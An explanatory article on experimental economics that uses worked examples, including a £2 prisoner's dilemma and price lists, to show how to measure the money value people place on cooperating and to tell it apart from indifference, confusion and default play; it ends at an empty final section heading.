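# Measuring the value of cooperation in social dilemmas, and telling it apart from indifference and default play

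## Why does choosing to cooperate not show that a player values cooperation?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person earns more by not cooperating, yet all earn more if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) gives overfishing, traffic jams and listening to public radio without donating as everyday cases. Economists and psychologists study such situations with small games that people play for real money. Many players cooperate in these games, although cooperating costs them money and nobody can make them do it. Some of them probably value cooperation, but their choice alone does not show that they do, because people can cooperate for different reasons and some do so for no reason.

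### A dilemma in pounds

Ann and Ben have £4 each. Each can pay £2 to have the experimenter give the other £6. They decide at the same time, play once and cannot talk. Paying counts as cooperating, and keeping the £2 counts as defecting. In the table, Ann's earnings come first.

| | Ben pays | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann pays** | £8, £8 | £2, £10 |
| **Ann keeps** | £10, £2 | £4, £4 |

If Ben pays, Ann ends with £8 by paying too (4 − 2 + 6) and £10 by keeping her money. If Ben keeps his money, she ends with £2 by paying and £4 by keeping. Keeping leaves her £2 better off in both cases. Game theorists call an option dominant when it earns more than the alternative whatever the other player does. Keeping is dominant for Ben too, by the same reasoning. If both keep their money, they end with £4 each, but they would have had £8 each if both had paid.

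This is a prisoner's dilemma. A two-player game has this form if a lone defector earns most, followed by each of two cooperators, each of two defectors, and a lone cooperator. Here those payoffs are £10, £8, £4 and £2. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the £2 game, unlike some prisoner's dilemmas, paying costs exactly £2 whatever the other player does, because the highest and lowest payoffs add up to the same sum as the two middle ones (£12). If the lone payer ended with nothing instead of £2, paying would cost Ann £2 when Ben pays and £4 when he keeps, so the sacrifice she thought she was making would depend on what she expected him to do.

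The dominance argument is about money. A player who wants only money and understands the payoff table will keep the £2. Anyone who pays therefore wants something besides money, has not understood the table, or is not using it to choose. The experimenter cannot tell which from the payment alone.

### Larger groups

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version Andreoni (1995) ran in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, five players receive 60 tokens each. A token a player keeps earns that player one cent. A token in the common account earns every member of the group half a cent, including the contributor, so contributing it costs the contributor a net half a cent and earns the group two and a half cents. Keeping everything is the dominant strategy and leaves each player with 60 cents if all do it, whereas each gets 150 cents if all contribute everything. Anderson,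 Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, write a player's earnings as ω − x + mX, where ω is the player's starting sum, x the player's own contribution, X the group's total contribution and m what each member receives per unit contributed. With n players, the game is a dilemma when m is between 1/n and 1, because the group then gains from each contribution but the contributor gets back less than they put in. Andreoni reports that in earlier experiments of ten rounds, players generally began by contributing about half of what they had and were down to 15–25 per cent by the end.

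In a threshold game, the group succeeds only if enough members cooperate. Suppose five players have £4 each and can either pay £2 or keep it, and everyone receives £6 if at least three pay. The possible earnings are the same four sums as in Ann and Ben's game, but keeping is no longer dominant. If exactly two others pay, a player who also pays earns £8 instead of £4. If fewer than two others pay, her £2 is wasted, and if three or more do, the group succeeds anyway and she earns £10 by keeping instead of £8 by paying. So a player who doesn't care about anyone else's earnings may still pay because she expects her payment to make the difference. Robyn Dawes's 1980 definition of a social dilemma requires defecting to be dominant, which excludes this game. Van Lange and colleagues prefer a wider definition, which requires only that defecting is sometimes tempting and that everyone loses if all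 defect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a threshold game about avoiding a loss. Groups of students had ten rounds to collect a target sum from their own money, and if a group fell short, each member had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. Only half of the groups reached the target.

### Four players who pay

Suppose four different people each play one round of the £2 game in Ann's place, and all four pay.

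One of them values cooperating. She has read the table correctly, knows that paying will cost her £2, and prefers to pay.

Another player is indifferent between paying £2 and keeping it, and happens to pay. Someone who cared only about money would keep the £2, so his indifference needs explaining. It could arise in two ways. Whatever draws him towards paying may be worth exactly £2 to him, which makes the options equal at this price. Or he may not treat the sums on the screen as money, for example because he doubts that anyone will ever pay them out.

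The third plays a default, taking the helpful-looking option in every game an experimenter gives her. She would have paid whether the price was 10p or £3.90, and whether Ben stood to gain £6 or nothing.

The fourth pays because he wants money and mistakenly thinks that paying will make him richer. Perhaps he thinks the £6 goes to him in return for his £2. Or perhaps he compares the £8 each player gets when both pay with the £4 each gets when neither does, and overlooks that he controls only his own decision.

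The experimenter's data contain the same entry for each of the four. Suppose that 40 players out of 100 pay. That figure could come from 40 players who value cooperating and 60 who want only money. It could also come from 40 confused players and the same 60, or from 80 indifferent players who toss a coin and 20 who keep. The cooperation rate is a single number, so it can't determine the shares of several kinds of player. Recruiting a thousand more people would make the rate more precise but wouldn't show which mix of players produced it.

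### Random error

Andreoni divided the explanations for cooperation into kindness, meaning benevolence or social custom of any sort, and confusion, meaning a failure to grasp the incentives. Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, use "confused" both for players who make errors and for players who do not understand the game. It is better to separate the two, since a player can understand the £2 game and still press the wrong button, or decide carelessly because so little is at stake.

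Errors in these games inflate measured cooperation because they cannot cancel out. The contribution that earns a player the most is zero, and nobody can contribute less than that, so, as Andreoni points out, a player can only err by giving too much. Similarly, if Ann means to keep her money but gives it away by mistake, the experimenter records her as cooperating.

Anderson and colleagues put this into a formal model. They assume that a player chooses each option with a probability that rises with its payoff, so that expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. For a choice between paying and keeping, with no concern for the other player, their rule (the logit rule) reduces to

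P(pay) = 1 / (1 + exp(c/μ))

where c is the cost of paying and μ, also in pounds here, measures how prone the player is to error. In the £2 game c is 2. When μ is close to zero nobody pays. When μ is 5, about 40 per cent pay, although not one of them cares about Ben or has misread the table. As μ grows without limit the share approaches 50 per cent and never passes it, so error of this kind could not account for a rate of, say, 70 per cent. It can, however, imitate a response to price. With μ still at 5, raising the cost from £2 to £4 lowers the share of payers from 40 to 31 per cent. A group that pays less often when paying costs more is therefore not necessarily a group that weighs cooperation against money.

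The word "error" may be too strong. Anderson and colleagues note that the formula also fits players who make no mistakes but whose tastes vary in ways an outsider cannot observe. In *Altruism, Reputation, and Noise in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey thought a good deal of the data could be noise, whether from mistakes or from varying tastes. They concluded that many earlier findings are consistent with random variation among people who are on average neither altruistic nor spiteful.

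### Indifference and default play

Indifference and default play can both look like not caring, but they differ in how the player responds to payment. An indifferent player will keep his money or pay it depending on which choice earns him an extra penny, provided the penny comes in a form he counts as money. A player who pays by default goes on paying as the price rises. A single round at £2 can't show this difference, so an experimenter has to vary the price, for example with a list of choices at rising prices.

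Having players repeat the same choice is a weaker test for telling indifference from a default. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, studied an experiment in which participants saw the same menus repeatedly without feedback. In such a design, an indifferent player may well pay on some occasions and keep the money on others, while a player with a default always makes the same choice. But errors also produce variation, and an indifferent player may stay with the first option on the screen because he has no reason to switch. His choices would then look the same as those of a player with a default, unless he were offered a penny to switch.

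Indecisiveness, in which a person cannot rank the options, resembles both indifference and default play. Gerasimou (2021) distinguishes it from indifference and describes both as challenging to infer from choices or to tell apart from a strict preference. His laboratory experiment let subjects select more than one option from a menu, whereas experiments usually make them choose just one. In the penny test, someone torn between loyalty to Ben and the £2 may be just as torn when the £2 becomes £2.01, so a player's failure to react to a small payment does not show that they are playing a default.

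Default play describes behaviour and leaves the motive open. It can come from habit, from inattention, or from caring a great deal about the principle of helping whenever one can. If the highest price of cooperating is £4, a player who would give up £50 rather than defect will make the same choices as one who cooperates without reading the prices.

### What a cooperator might value

If a player does value cooperating, we still have to ask what she values about it. Van Lange and colleagues draw on interdependence theory, a framework in social psychology, for the idea that players convert the payoffs they are given into their own, which also reflect things like what others get. An altruist wants the other person to have more. Suppose Ann counts each pound of Ben's as worth 50p of her own. The four outcomes are then worth 12 to her if both pay, 11 if only Ben does, 7 if only she does and 6 if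 neither does, so paying is her dominant option. She will pay whenever a pound of Ben's is worth more than a third of a pound to her, because she gives up £2 to give Ben £6.

Warm glow is satisfaction from giving, whatever the gift achieves. A player moved only by warm glow would be just as willing to pay whether Ben received £3 or £6.

Inequality aversion is a dislike of unequal earnings. If Ben pays and Ann keeps, she finishes £8 ahead of him. Paying would close the gap but cost her £2, so she will pay if each pound of her lead bothers her more than losing 25p would. If Ben keeps, paying would put her £8 behind, so inequality aversion gives her a reason to pay only if she expects Ben to pay.

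Conditional cooperation means cooperating only if others do or are likely to. Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel proposed an early version, goal-expectation theory, in 1977. As Van Lange and colleagues summarise it, the theory holds that people cooperate only when they both have the goal of cooperating and expect others to cooperate. The cooperation rate can therefore also miss players who value cooperation. If a woman would gladly pay if Ben did too, but expects him to keep his money, she keeps hers, and the experimenter counts her as a defector.

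Researchers who tried to tell these motives apart in contribution data got conflicting results. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, varied from round to round what players could earn by keeping their money. They found a warm-glow effect that was small on average and varied across people, and they rejected an effect of altruism. Anderson and colleagues fitted their error model to data from other public goods experiments and found significant altruism but no evidence of warm glow. Both teams found considerable noise. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), two of whom had worked on the error model, still saw no consensus on what drives behaviour in these experiments.

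## How can the value of cooperating be measured in money?

An experimenter can measure how much a player values cooperating by raising its cost until she stops. The highest cost she accepts is the value, in money, that she places on the act of cooperating. This differs from the amount she would take instead of playing the game at all, though the two are easy to confuse.

### The act and the situation

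Suppose that Ann, in the £2 game with Ben, would give up at most £3.40 to pay rather than keep her money, whatever Ben does. The value of the act to her is then £3.40. The value of the situation is the sure sum she regards as equal to playing the game with both options open to her. This sum depends on what she expects Ben to do. Say she thinks Ben is as likely to pay as to keep, and judges uncertain sums by their average. Keeping earns her £10 or £4, which averages £7. Paying earns her £8 or £2, which averages £5, and adding the £3.40 value of the act brings this to £8.40. She would therefore choose to pay, and the value of the situation to her is £8.40.

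In general, the value of the situation in this game is

S = 4 + 6q + max(0, w − c)

where q is the probability that Ben pays, w the most the player would give up to cooperate, and c the cost of cooperating. Only the last term has anything to do with cooperating. A player who wants only money (w = 0) and is certain that Ben will pay values the game at £10, which is more than Ann does. If Ann became certain that Ben would keep his money, her figure would fall to £5.40, although she would be as willing to cooperate as before. And a player with a w of £1.50 keeps her money in the £2 game, so her w drops out of the formula altogether. What someone would pay for a seat in the game is therefore a poor guide to what she would pay to cooperate in it.

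### A price list

Economists often use price lists to measure attitudes to risk. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) describes the usual procedure. A person chooses several times between the same lottery and a sure sum that changes with each question. The experimenter then picks one question at random and pays the person according to their answer to it.

The same procedure can be used to vary the cost of cooperating. Ann now starts with £6 instead of £4, so she can afford every row. In each row she either pays the cost shown, so that Ben receives £6, or keeps her money. As before, Ben chooses once whether to pay £2, and he does not see Ann's list. Ann earns £6 minus anything she pays, plus another £6 if Ben pays.

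| Cost to Ann | Ann's earnings if she pays (Ben pays / Ben keeps) | Ann's earnings if she keeps (Ben pays / Ben keeps) | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £12 / £6 | £12 / £6 | pay |
| £1 | £11 / £5 | £12 / £6 | pay |
| £2 | £10 / £4 | £12 / £6 | pay |
| £3 | £9 / £3 | £12 / £6 | pay |
| £4 | £8 / £2 | £12 / £6 | keep |
| £5 | £7 / £1 | £12 / £6 | keep |
| £6 | £6 / £0 | £12 / £6 | keep |

Ann's switching price is £3, the highest cost at which she still pays. Her true value is between £3 and £4 inclusive, because someone who values the act at exactly its cost is indifferent and may tick either box. Only the rows from £1 to £5 are dilemmas. At £0 Ann loses nothing by paying, and at £6 she gives up exactly what Ben receives, so the pair are no better off.

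Ann does best by answering truthfully because each answer counts only if the computer draws that row. If she overstates her value and pays in the £4 row, she has a one in seven chance of giving up £4 for something worth £3.40 to her. If she understates it and keeps her money in the £3 row, she has a one in seven chance of keeping £3 instead of getting something worth £3.40 to her.

The argument assumes that she trusts the draw, treats each row as if it were the only one, and gets her satisfaction from actually cooperating. Suppose instead that she gets 50p worth of satisfaction from ticking the generous box, whether or not the computer draws that row. In a single real round she would cooperate only at costs up to 50p. On the list, a £3 tick costs her £3 only one time in seven, or about 43p on average, so she ticks it. The experimenter then records a switching price of £3, six times the most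 she would give up to cooperate in a single round.

Smaller steps would narrow the interval, but they lengthen the list, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that price lists can already be demanding enough to cause errors or make people give up. The experimenter could instead follow Ann's first list with a second one running from £3 to £4 in 10p steps, but if she expects this, she can pretend to switch at £1 so that the second list offers her lower prices. To remove this incentive, the experimenter can draw the paid row from every price between £0 and £6 and use Ann's answers to infer her choice at prices she never saw.

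### Stating a price

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, published in 1964, replaces the list with one number. Ann states the most she would give up to cooperate. A computer then draws a price between £0 and £6, with every price equally likely. If the price is at or below her number, she cooperates at that price. If it is above, she keeps her money.

The number she states determines only whether she cooperates, because the computer's draw sets the price. If she states £5 and the computer draws £4.50, she gives up £4.50 for something worth £3.40 to her and loses £1.10. If she states £2 and the computer draws £2.50, she misses a gain of 90p. When she states a price s and her true value is w, her average gain is (ws − s²/2)/6, which is highest at s = w. Stating her true value earns her about 96p on average, compared with 75p for stating £5 and 80p for stating £2.

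Ann does best on average by answering truthfully, but the method gives her little incentive to answer carefully. A misstatement costs her (s − w)²/12 on average, which is about 8p if her answer is £1 out and 2p if it is 50p out.

Späth (2023) notes in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* that some economists, including Karni and Safra (1987) and Horowitz (2006), deny that truthful answers are optimal even in theory. When Ann states a price, she chooses a gamble over all the prices the computer might draw. The standard argument for truthful answers relies on her judging each possible outcome on its own. If paying £3 would upset her because she had hoped to pay 50p, her best answer may differ from her true value.

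To answer truthfully, Ann must also know what cooperating is worth to her. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows formally that when people do not yet know what a product is worth to them and learning it takes effort, the average of their stated values can be a poor estimate of what they would want if informed. An error of £1 puts only 8p at stake, so few players have a reason to think hard about what cooperating is worth to them.

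### The second-price auction

An experimenter could run a second-price auction in which four people in Ann's position, each with her own partner, bid for a single chance to cooperate. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and her partner receives £6.

Ann should again bid £3.40. If the highest rival bid is £2.50, she wins, pays £2.50 and gains 90p. She would pay the same if she bid higher, and would miss the gain if she bid £2. If the highest rival bid is £4, she would have to bid more than £4 to win, and would then lose 60p.

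Because other people set the price here, Ann's bid is accurate only if she cares solely about whether she herself wins. This assumption isn't needed when a computer draws the price at random. If she wants somebody to receive £6, a rival's win gives her that for free, and she may bid nothing. If she hates to lose, she bids too much. Either way, her bid no longer equals what she would give up to cooperate with Ben. The experimenter can use the same auction to sell seats in the game, but the bids then measure the value of the situation.

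### The certainty equivalent

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that a person values as much as the gamble. For the £2 game, an experimenter could give Ann a list of choices between playing the game and taking a sure sum, with the sums rising from £4 to £12. Given the expectations above, she chooses the game when the sure sum is £8 or less and the money when it is £9 or more, so playing is worth between £8 and £9 to her. As with the first list, she has reason to answer truthfully because each answer affects only its own row.

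The sure sum used to measure a move's value must not be a payoff in the game, because changing it would then change the game. In an experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, players chose between a safe payoff, which varied from €1.50 to €15, and an option that paid €15 if enough others chose it too. Players typically switched to the safe payoff once it was high enough, but each new sum created a new game in which the other players might also behave differently. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, point out that a switching point therefore gives an exact value only for the game in which the player is indifferent between the two moves, and an upper or lower bound for the other games. In their own experiment, they asked players for a certainty equivalent for each action in a game, and the stated sums did not affect the game's payoffs.

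Asking about each action separately also makes it possible to separate the value of the act from the value of the situation. The £2 game would be worth £8.40 to Ann if she had to commit to paying, and £7 if she had to commit to keeping. She therefore gains £1.40 by cooperating after the £2 cost, so the act is worth £3.40 to her before the cost. Her hopes about Ben raise both figures equally, so the subtraction removes them. This works exactly only because Ann judges uncertain sums by their average.

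### Why the list needs a £0 row

An indifferent player neither gains nor loses by cooperating at £0. He may cooperate every time at that price, perhaps because that box comes first or looks kinder, but he stops at the first positive price. Suppose 90 out of 100 players cooperate at £0 and 30 of them still cooperate at £1. An experimenter who offered only the £0 choice would report 90% cooperation. The full list of prices shows that 60 of those 90 players stop cooperating by the time the price reaches £1, and all 60 could be indifferent.

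If the list began at £1, the indifferent players would keep their money in every row, and so would anyone who wanted Ben to get nothing. The £0 row helps to tell them apart. Errors aside, whichever option a player chooses at £0, cooperating or defecting, they do not strictly prefer the other.

With £1 steps, an indifferent player still looks the same as one who would give up 60p to cooperate. Rows at 1p, 10p and 50p would separate them. It would also help to add a row in which the experimenter pays Ann £1 to cooperate. Almost nobody has a reason to refuse that, so the share who do refuse is a rough measure of how often people make mistakes.

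In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) put players in groups of four. Each player drew a new private value for a token before every decision, then chose whether to keep the token or contribute it. When the token was worth less to a player than her own share of the return from contributing it, contributing was also the selfish choice, yet players kept the token in 4 per cent of those decisions. When contributing would cost a player more than the whole group gained, experienced players contributed only once in 129 opportunities.

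Palfrey and Prisbrey used the choices to estimate a cutpoint, the ratio at which a player switches from contributing a token to keeping it. The ratio is the token's value divided by what the player gets back from contributing it. A player who wants only money has a cutpoint of 1. The single cutpoint that best fitted the whole group was 1.1, and it misclassified 12.5 per cent of decisions. On the whole, players would contribute a token worth up to about a tenth more than their own return from it.

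Goeree and colleagues argue that noise should have a larger effect when the net cost of contributing is small. Under the logit rule from the previous section, with μ at £1, a player who wants only money cooperates half the time when cooperating costs £0, 27 per cent of the time at £1 and 12 per cent of the time at £2. Cooperation at £3 or £4 is therefore better evidence of a motive than cooperation at £0 or £1, a difference that is lost when all the rows are averaged together.

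### What spoils the reading

Some players switch more than once. Suppose Ann pays at £0, £1 and £3 but keeps her money at £2 and from £4 upwards. No single value fits these answers, since anyone willing to give up £3 should be willing to give up £2. The experimenter can drop her from the data, which may remove confused players but also make players look more consistent than they are. He can have the software allow only one switch, which hides the confusion without removing it. Or he can report an interval from £1 to £4, assuming that her answer at either £2 or £3 was a slip.

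Switching several times is not always a mistake, however. Bruttel and colleagues describe an experiment by Chierchia and colleagues in which most players switched once in the stag hunt, a game that rewards matching the other player, but several times in a market-entry game, which rewards doing the opposite of what others do. In a market-entry game, a player who changes her mind about what the others will do has good reason to change her own choice. The same could happen on Ann's list if Ben's cost rose along with hers, because she would have to guess again in every row whether he would pay. Ben's cost stays at £2 to avoid this.

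A player who pays in all seven rows has a value of at least £6, and the list gives no upper limit. If 20 players out of 100 do this, the experimenter cannot calculate the group's average value. Recording their values as £6 makes the average too low if any of them would have paid more, and leaving them out removes the most cooperative people. The median can still be calculated as long as fewer than half of the players pay in every row. A player who never pays has a value of zero or less.

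People also tend to choose the middle of a list, which is called the compromise effect. Ann switches at £3, the middle row of her list, so her answer is a little suspect. The experimenter can check for this effect by giving some players a list that runs to £10, and more money to start with. If the average switching price rises among players who would have stopped well before £6 on the short list, the layout is producing part of the result.

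If Ann is unsure what Ben will do, her switching price can also reflect her guess about him and her attitude to risk, as well as her preference. So far she has valued the act at £3.40 whatever he does. Suppose instead that she is a conditional cooperator, and that cooperating is worth £5 to her if Ben pays and nothing if he keeps. If she is neutral towards risk, she will give up at most £2.50 when she thinks he is equally likely to pay or keep, and at most £1.50 when she thinks he has a 30% chance of paying. If she dislikes risk, she will give up less, because the cost is certain and the benefit is not.

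Risk aversion is common enough for this to matter. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* reports that in Holt and Laury's price-list experiments, 56–81 per cent of participants were averse to risk, 13–29 per cent were neutral and 6–15 per cent sought it. The simplest remedy is to have Ann fill in two lists, one that applies if Ben pays and one that applies if he keeps, so that neither involves uncertainty about his choice. The conditional cooperator in the example would switch at £5 on the first list and £0 on the second. An experimenter who wants to measure the value of the situation has to keep the uncertainty. Bruttel and colleagues deal with it by also asking people to value lotteries with the same possible payoffs as the game.

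### How accurate are the answers?

Economists have tested the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method by asking people to price an object of known value. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) used an object worth $2. According to Späth, only 16.7 per cent of their participants stated $2, and 7.9 per cent did so in a replication by Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019).

Späth ran a similar test in Potsdam with 150 people and deliberately brief instructions. Half received a virtual object worth 60 cents and half one worth 30 cents. Each person named a minimum selling price, and a computer drew an offer between 0 and 100 cents. Only 13.3 per cent of people with the 60-cent object and 5.3 per cent of those with the 30-cent object named a price that maximised their earnings. The average price was 73 cents for the 60-cent object and 54 cents for the 30-cent object.

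Späth concludes that the method is unreliable for valuing one object but suitable for comparing several, because people asked more for the more valuable object. The method got the order right but understated the difference, showing a true gap of 30 cents as 19 cents. An experimenter who subtracts one switching price from another should therefore expect to detect a large difference but may well underestimate it.

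Cason and Plott's explanation is that some participants seem to think they will receive the price they name, rather than the price the computer draws. A seller who believed this would do best to ask 80 cents for the object worth 60 and 65 cents for the object worth 30. In Späth's data, 80 was the most common price for the first object, but 50 and 60 were the most common for the second, so the explanation fits only the first object. Bull and colleagues also found that this misunderstanding could explain answers under the method but not choices in closely related tasks. If Ann made this mistake when stating her price for cooperating, she would try to get a bargain by naming £1.70, half her true value.

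The incentives in Späth's experiment were also weak. Someone who asked 73 cents for the object worth 60 lost less than one cent on average, and someone who asked 54 for the object worth 30 lost about three. Participants who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to name an optimal price, which suggests that better explanations would help. *Testing willingness to pay elicitation mechanisms in the field* (Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues, 2021) found that 86 per cent of people in rural Uganda bid optimally for a voucher of known value. People can therefore do better with this method than they did in the laboratory, but the two settings differ in too many ways to credit the instructions alone.

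People who understand the procedure can still give distorted answers. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015) used a price-list version of the method in an experiment on buying and selling prices, and identified the participants who understood it. Even those participants demanded more to sell a good than they would pay to buy it. The same person may therefore give different sums when asked "How much would you give up to help Ben?" and "How much would we have to pay you not to help him?"

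For ordinary goods, the method's values can be checked against real purchases. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which the method's values did not differ significantly from those based on real purchases. Cooperation is not sold, so its value can't be checked this way. The method could instead be compared with other laboratory procedures, but Späth lists seven studies in which it gave significantly different values from procedures that should also make truthful answers optimal.

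Two procedures can give different results even when people's preferences are the same. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares single choices with stated values and price lists for decisions about risk, but its central point also applies to cooperation. Suppose every player values cooperating at £3 and makes errors that follow a bell curve around that figure, with a standard deviation of £2 in single choices and 80p in stated values. Then 69 per cent will pay £2 to cooperate in a single round, while 89 per cent will state a value above £2, only because the stated values in this example are less noisy.

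In 70–80 per cent of the experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues examined, people looked more averse to risk in single choices than in valuations, as earlier researchers had reported. Yet in 80–90 per cent of the experiments, the two results were statistically compatible with stable preferences and noise. A more powerful test, which used choices and valuations from the same people and assumed bell-shaped errors, rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groupings of the data, but the differences had no consistent direction. So it is safer to compare one price list with another than with a cooperation rate from single rounds.

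## What is a dilemma-free version, and what does the comparison isolate?

From Ann's switching price of £3, an experimenter learns how much she will give up to cooperate, but not why. Part of the £3 might come from a misreading of the payoffs or a habit of ticking the kinder box. To find out, the experimenter can give her a second price list that matches the first except that the conflict between her own interest and the group's has gone. This second task is a dilemma-free version of the game. The value of cooperating is

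V = P(dilemma) − P(dilemma-free)

where each P is a switching price. If Ann gives up £3 in the dilemma and nothing in the dilemma-free version, V is £3.

Andreoni had already used this subtraction on contributions. As Palfrey and Prisbrey describe his method, he compared a standard public goods game with a similar one in which players had no reason to care about the group's total earnings. He attributed contributions in the altered game to confusion, and the extra contributions in the standard game to altruism. Subtracting prices would also show how much money each player's motive is worth to her.

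No published experiment appears to have elicited both switching prices from the same people and subtracted one from the other, but researchers have tested the parts of this design separately. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides an example of the dilemma half. It reports three experiments with 1,993 participants in total, one of which varied the dilemma's payoffs for each participant.

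Steinke and Trautmann (2021) come closest to a priced comparison. In *Preferences for the Far Future*, they asked a large population sample what they would pay for environmental benefits. Adding a cooperation problem, in the form of uncertainty about other people's preferences, significantly reduced what people would pay, both for benefits they would live to see and for benefits that would come long after their deaths. The formula above would give these respondents a negative V, but that wouldn't show that they disliked cooperating. They were pricing a better environment, and they may have thought their money less likely to achieve it once the result depended on other people. To price the act of cooperating, an experimenter has to keep the player's own prospects the same in both versions.

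### Three ways to change the game

In the solo version, nobody else gains or loses by the choice. Ann can still give up £3, but Ben gets nothing for it.

In the aligned version, cooperating is also best for Ann. Suppose the experimenter gives her a £2 bonus whenever she cooperates. Cooperating costs her £1 and gives Ben £6, so with the bonus she ends up £1 better off and has no financial reason to refuse.

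In the known-choice version, Ben has already chosen and Ann knows what he did, so she is no longer uncertain about him. This version is dilemma-free only in a loose sense. If Ann knows that Ben paid £2 for her, she still earns more by keeping her own money, so her interest and the pair's still conflict.

| Version | What it removes | What it keeps | What remains in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
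| Solo | Ben's gain | Ann's cost and her own chances of earning more | Concern for Ben's earnings, dislike of inequality, conditional cooperation, and any warm glow that needs a recipient |
| Aligned | Ann's financial reason to defect | Ben and his £6 | Ann's response to her own earnings |
| Known choice | Ann's uncertainty about Ben | Ann's cost and Ben's £6 | The effect of her expectations about Ben and her attitude to risk |

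Only the solo version gives a V that resembles the value of cooperating. Cooperating is worth £3.40 to Ann, so with the £2 bonus she would accept costs of up to £5.40. On a list with £1 steps she switches at £5, so V is £3 − £5 = −£2. An indifferent player switches at £0 in the dilemma and £2 with the bonus, so his V is also −£2. V is therefore minus the bonus for anyone who responds to money, whether or not they care about Ben. The bonus also doesn't keep the whole list aligned, since every row between £2 and £6 is still an ordinary dilemma with a smaller net cost. The aligned rows are still useful for checking whether players follow their own interest when it doesn't conflict with cooperating.

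The known-choice version also cancels too much. If Ann values cooperating at £3.40 whatever Ben does, she switches at £3 in both versions and V is zero, although she cares about Ben. The conditional cooperator from the previous section gives up £2.50 when she doesn't know Ben's choice, £5 when she knows he paid and nothing when she knows he kept his money. Her V is therefore −£2.50 if he paid and +£2.50 if he didn't, and neither figure measures what cooperation is worth to her. On their own, the two known-choice prices do show that her cooperation depends on his.

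### The four players again

The solo version of Ann's list has to keep her own earnings the same as in the dilemma. She again has £6 and faces the same seven costs, but if she pays, the money goes back to the experimenter. In the dilemma she could also receive £6 if Ben paid, so she needs the same chance of an extra £6 here. Before both lists, the experimenter can tell her that half of the earlier players in Ben's position paid. In the dilemma, Ann is paired with a real partner from the same pool of people. In the solo version, a computer picks one of the earlier players' recorded choices at random and adds £6 to her earnings if that player paid. As long as she expects her partner to behave like the earlier players, each row has the same possible earnings, with the same chances, in both lists.

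Without the extra £6, Ann would be poorer on average in the solo version, and she might hold on to her money for that reason alone. If the experimenter gave her the average of £3, her income would be safer than in the dilemma, and a cautious player might feel freer to spend it. Either way, V would include an effect that has nothing to do with Ben.

Four players now fill in both lists. Ann, the valuer, gives up £3 when Ben gains and nothing when nobody does. The indifferent player stops at the first positive price in both lists. The confused player thinks that paying makes the extra £6 40 percentage points more likely, which would be worth £2.40 to him on average. He makes the same mistake about the computer's draw, so he pays up to £2 in both lists. The default player ticks "pay" in every row of both lists.

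| Player | Switching price in the dilemma | Switching price in the solo version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuer | £3 | £0 | £3 |
| Indifferent | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Confused | £2 | £2 | £0 |
| Default | £6 or more | £6 or more | Unknown, but looks like £0 |

In the solo version, nothing depends on the choice at £0, so a player who ticks "keep" in that row also counts as switching at £0. An extra row in which the experimenter pays her £1 to cooperate would confirm this.

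Because the list moves in £1 steps, it gives only a range for each difference. The valuer's true price lies between £3 and £4 in the dilemma and between £0 and £1 in the solo version, so her V is between £2 and £4. For both the indifferent player and the confused player, V is between −£1 and £1.

The default player's answers give no range for V, because he pays every price on both lists. He might stop paying at £7 in both versions, so that V is zero, or at £20 in the dilemma and £7 in the solo version, so that V is £13. If the software records "paid in every row" as £6, the calculated difference will be £0 in both cases, and the experimenter may conclude that he places no value on cooperating. A longer list would help only if it included a price he refused.

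The solo version does distinguish him from a woman who would give up £50 rather than defect. Their answers in the dilemma are identical, but in the solo version she stops at £0 because she has no reason to give up money when nobody gains. Her V is at least £5. If her principle were to tick the generous-looking box whether or not it helps anyone, she would pay throughout both lists and her answers would again match his.

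### Why the experimenter needs both prices

Three of the four players have a difference that is zero or appears to be zero, each for a different reason. Readers can't tell these players apart from the differences alone, so an experimenter needs to report both switching prices and how many players reached the top of each list.

The same goes for averages. Suppose 100 people take part, 25 of each kind, and the experimenter records a switching price of £6 for the default players. The average switching price is £2.75 in the dilemma and £2 in the solo version, a difference of 75p. Suppose a second group contains 25 valuers and 75 people who want only money. Its averages are 75p and £0, so the difference is again 75p, even though 50 people in the first group give money away for nothing and nobody in the second group does.

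Subtraction also assumes that motives add. Suppose a player would pay £2 because of the confusion described above, and also values cooperating at £3. If the two motives add, she pays up to £5 in the dilemma and £2 in the solo version, so V is correctly £3. But if she ticks "pay" whenever either motive is enough by itself, she pays up to £3 in the dilemma and £2 in the solo version, so V is only £1. The experimenter can't tell from her two prices how her motives combined. This problem disappears when the solo price is close to zero, so a V of £3 is easier to believe when it comes from prices of £3 and £0 than from £6 and £3.

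V is less precise than either price because it combines the errors in both. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 80p, the error in V has a standard deviation of about £1.13. Individual values of V are therefore unreliable, but the standard error of the average for a group of 100 would be only about 11p. Errors can also bias V. On a list that starts at £0, someone whose true solo price is £0 can err only upwards, which makes V too small. Including rows that pay the player to cooperate allows errors in the other direction too.

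### What aligned choices reveal about error

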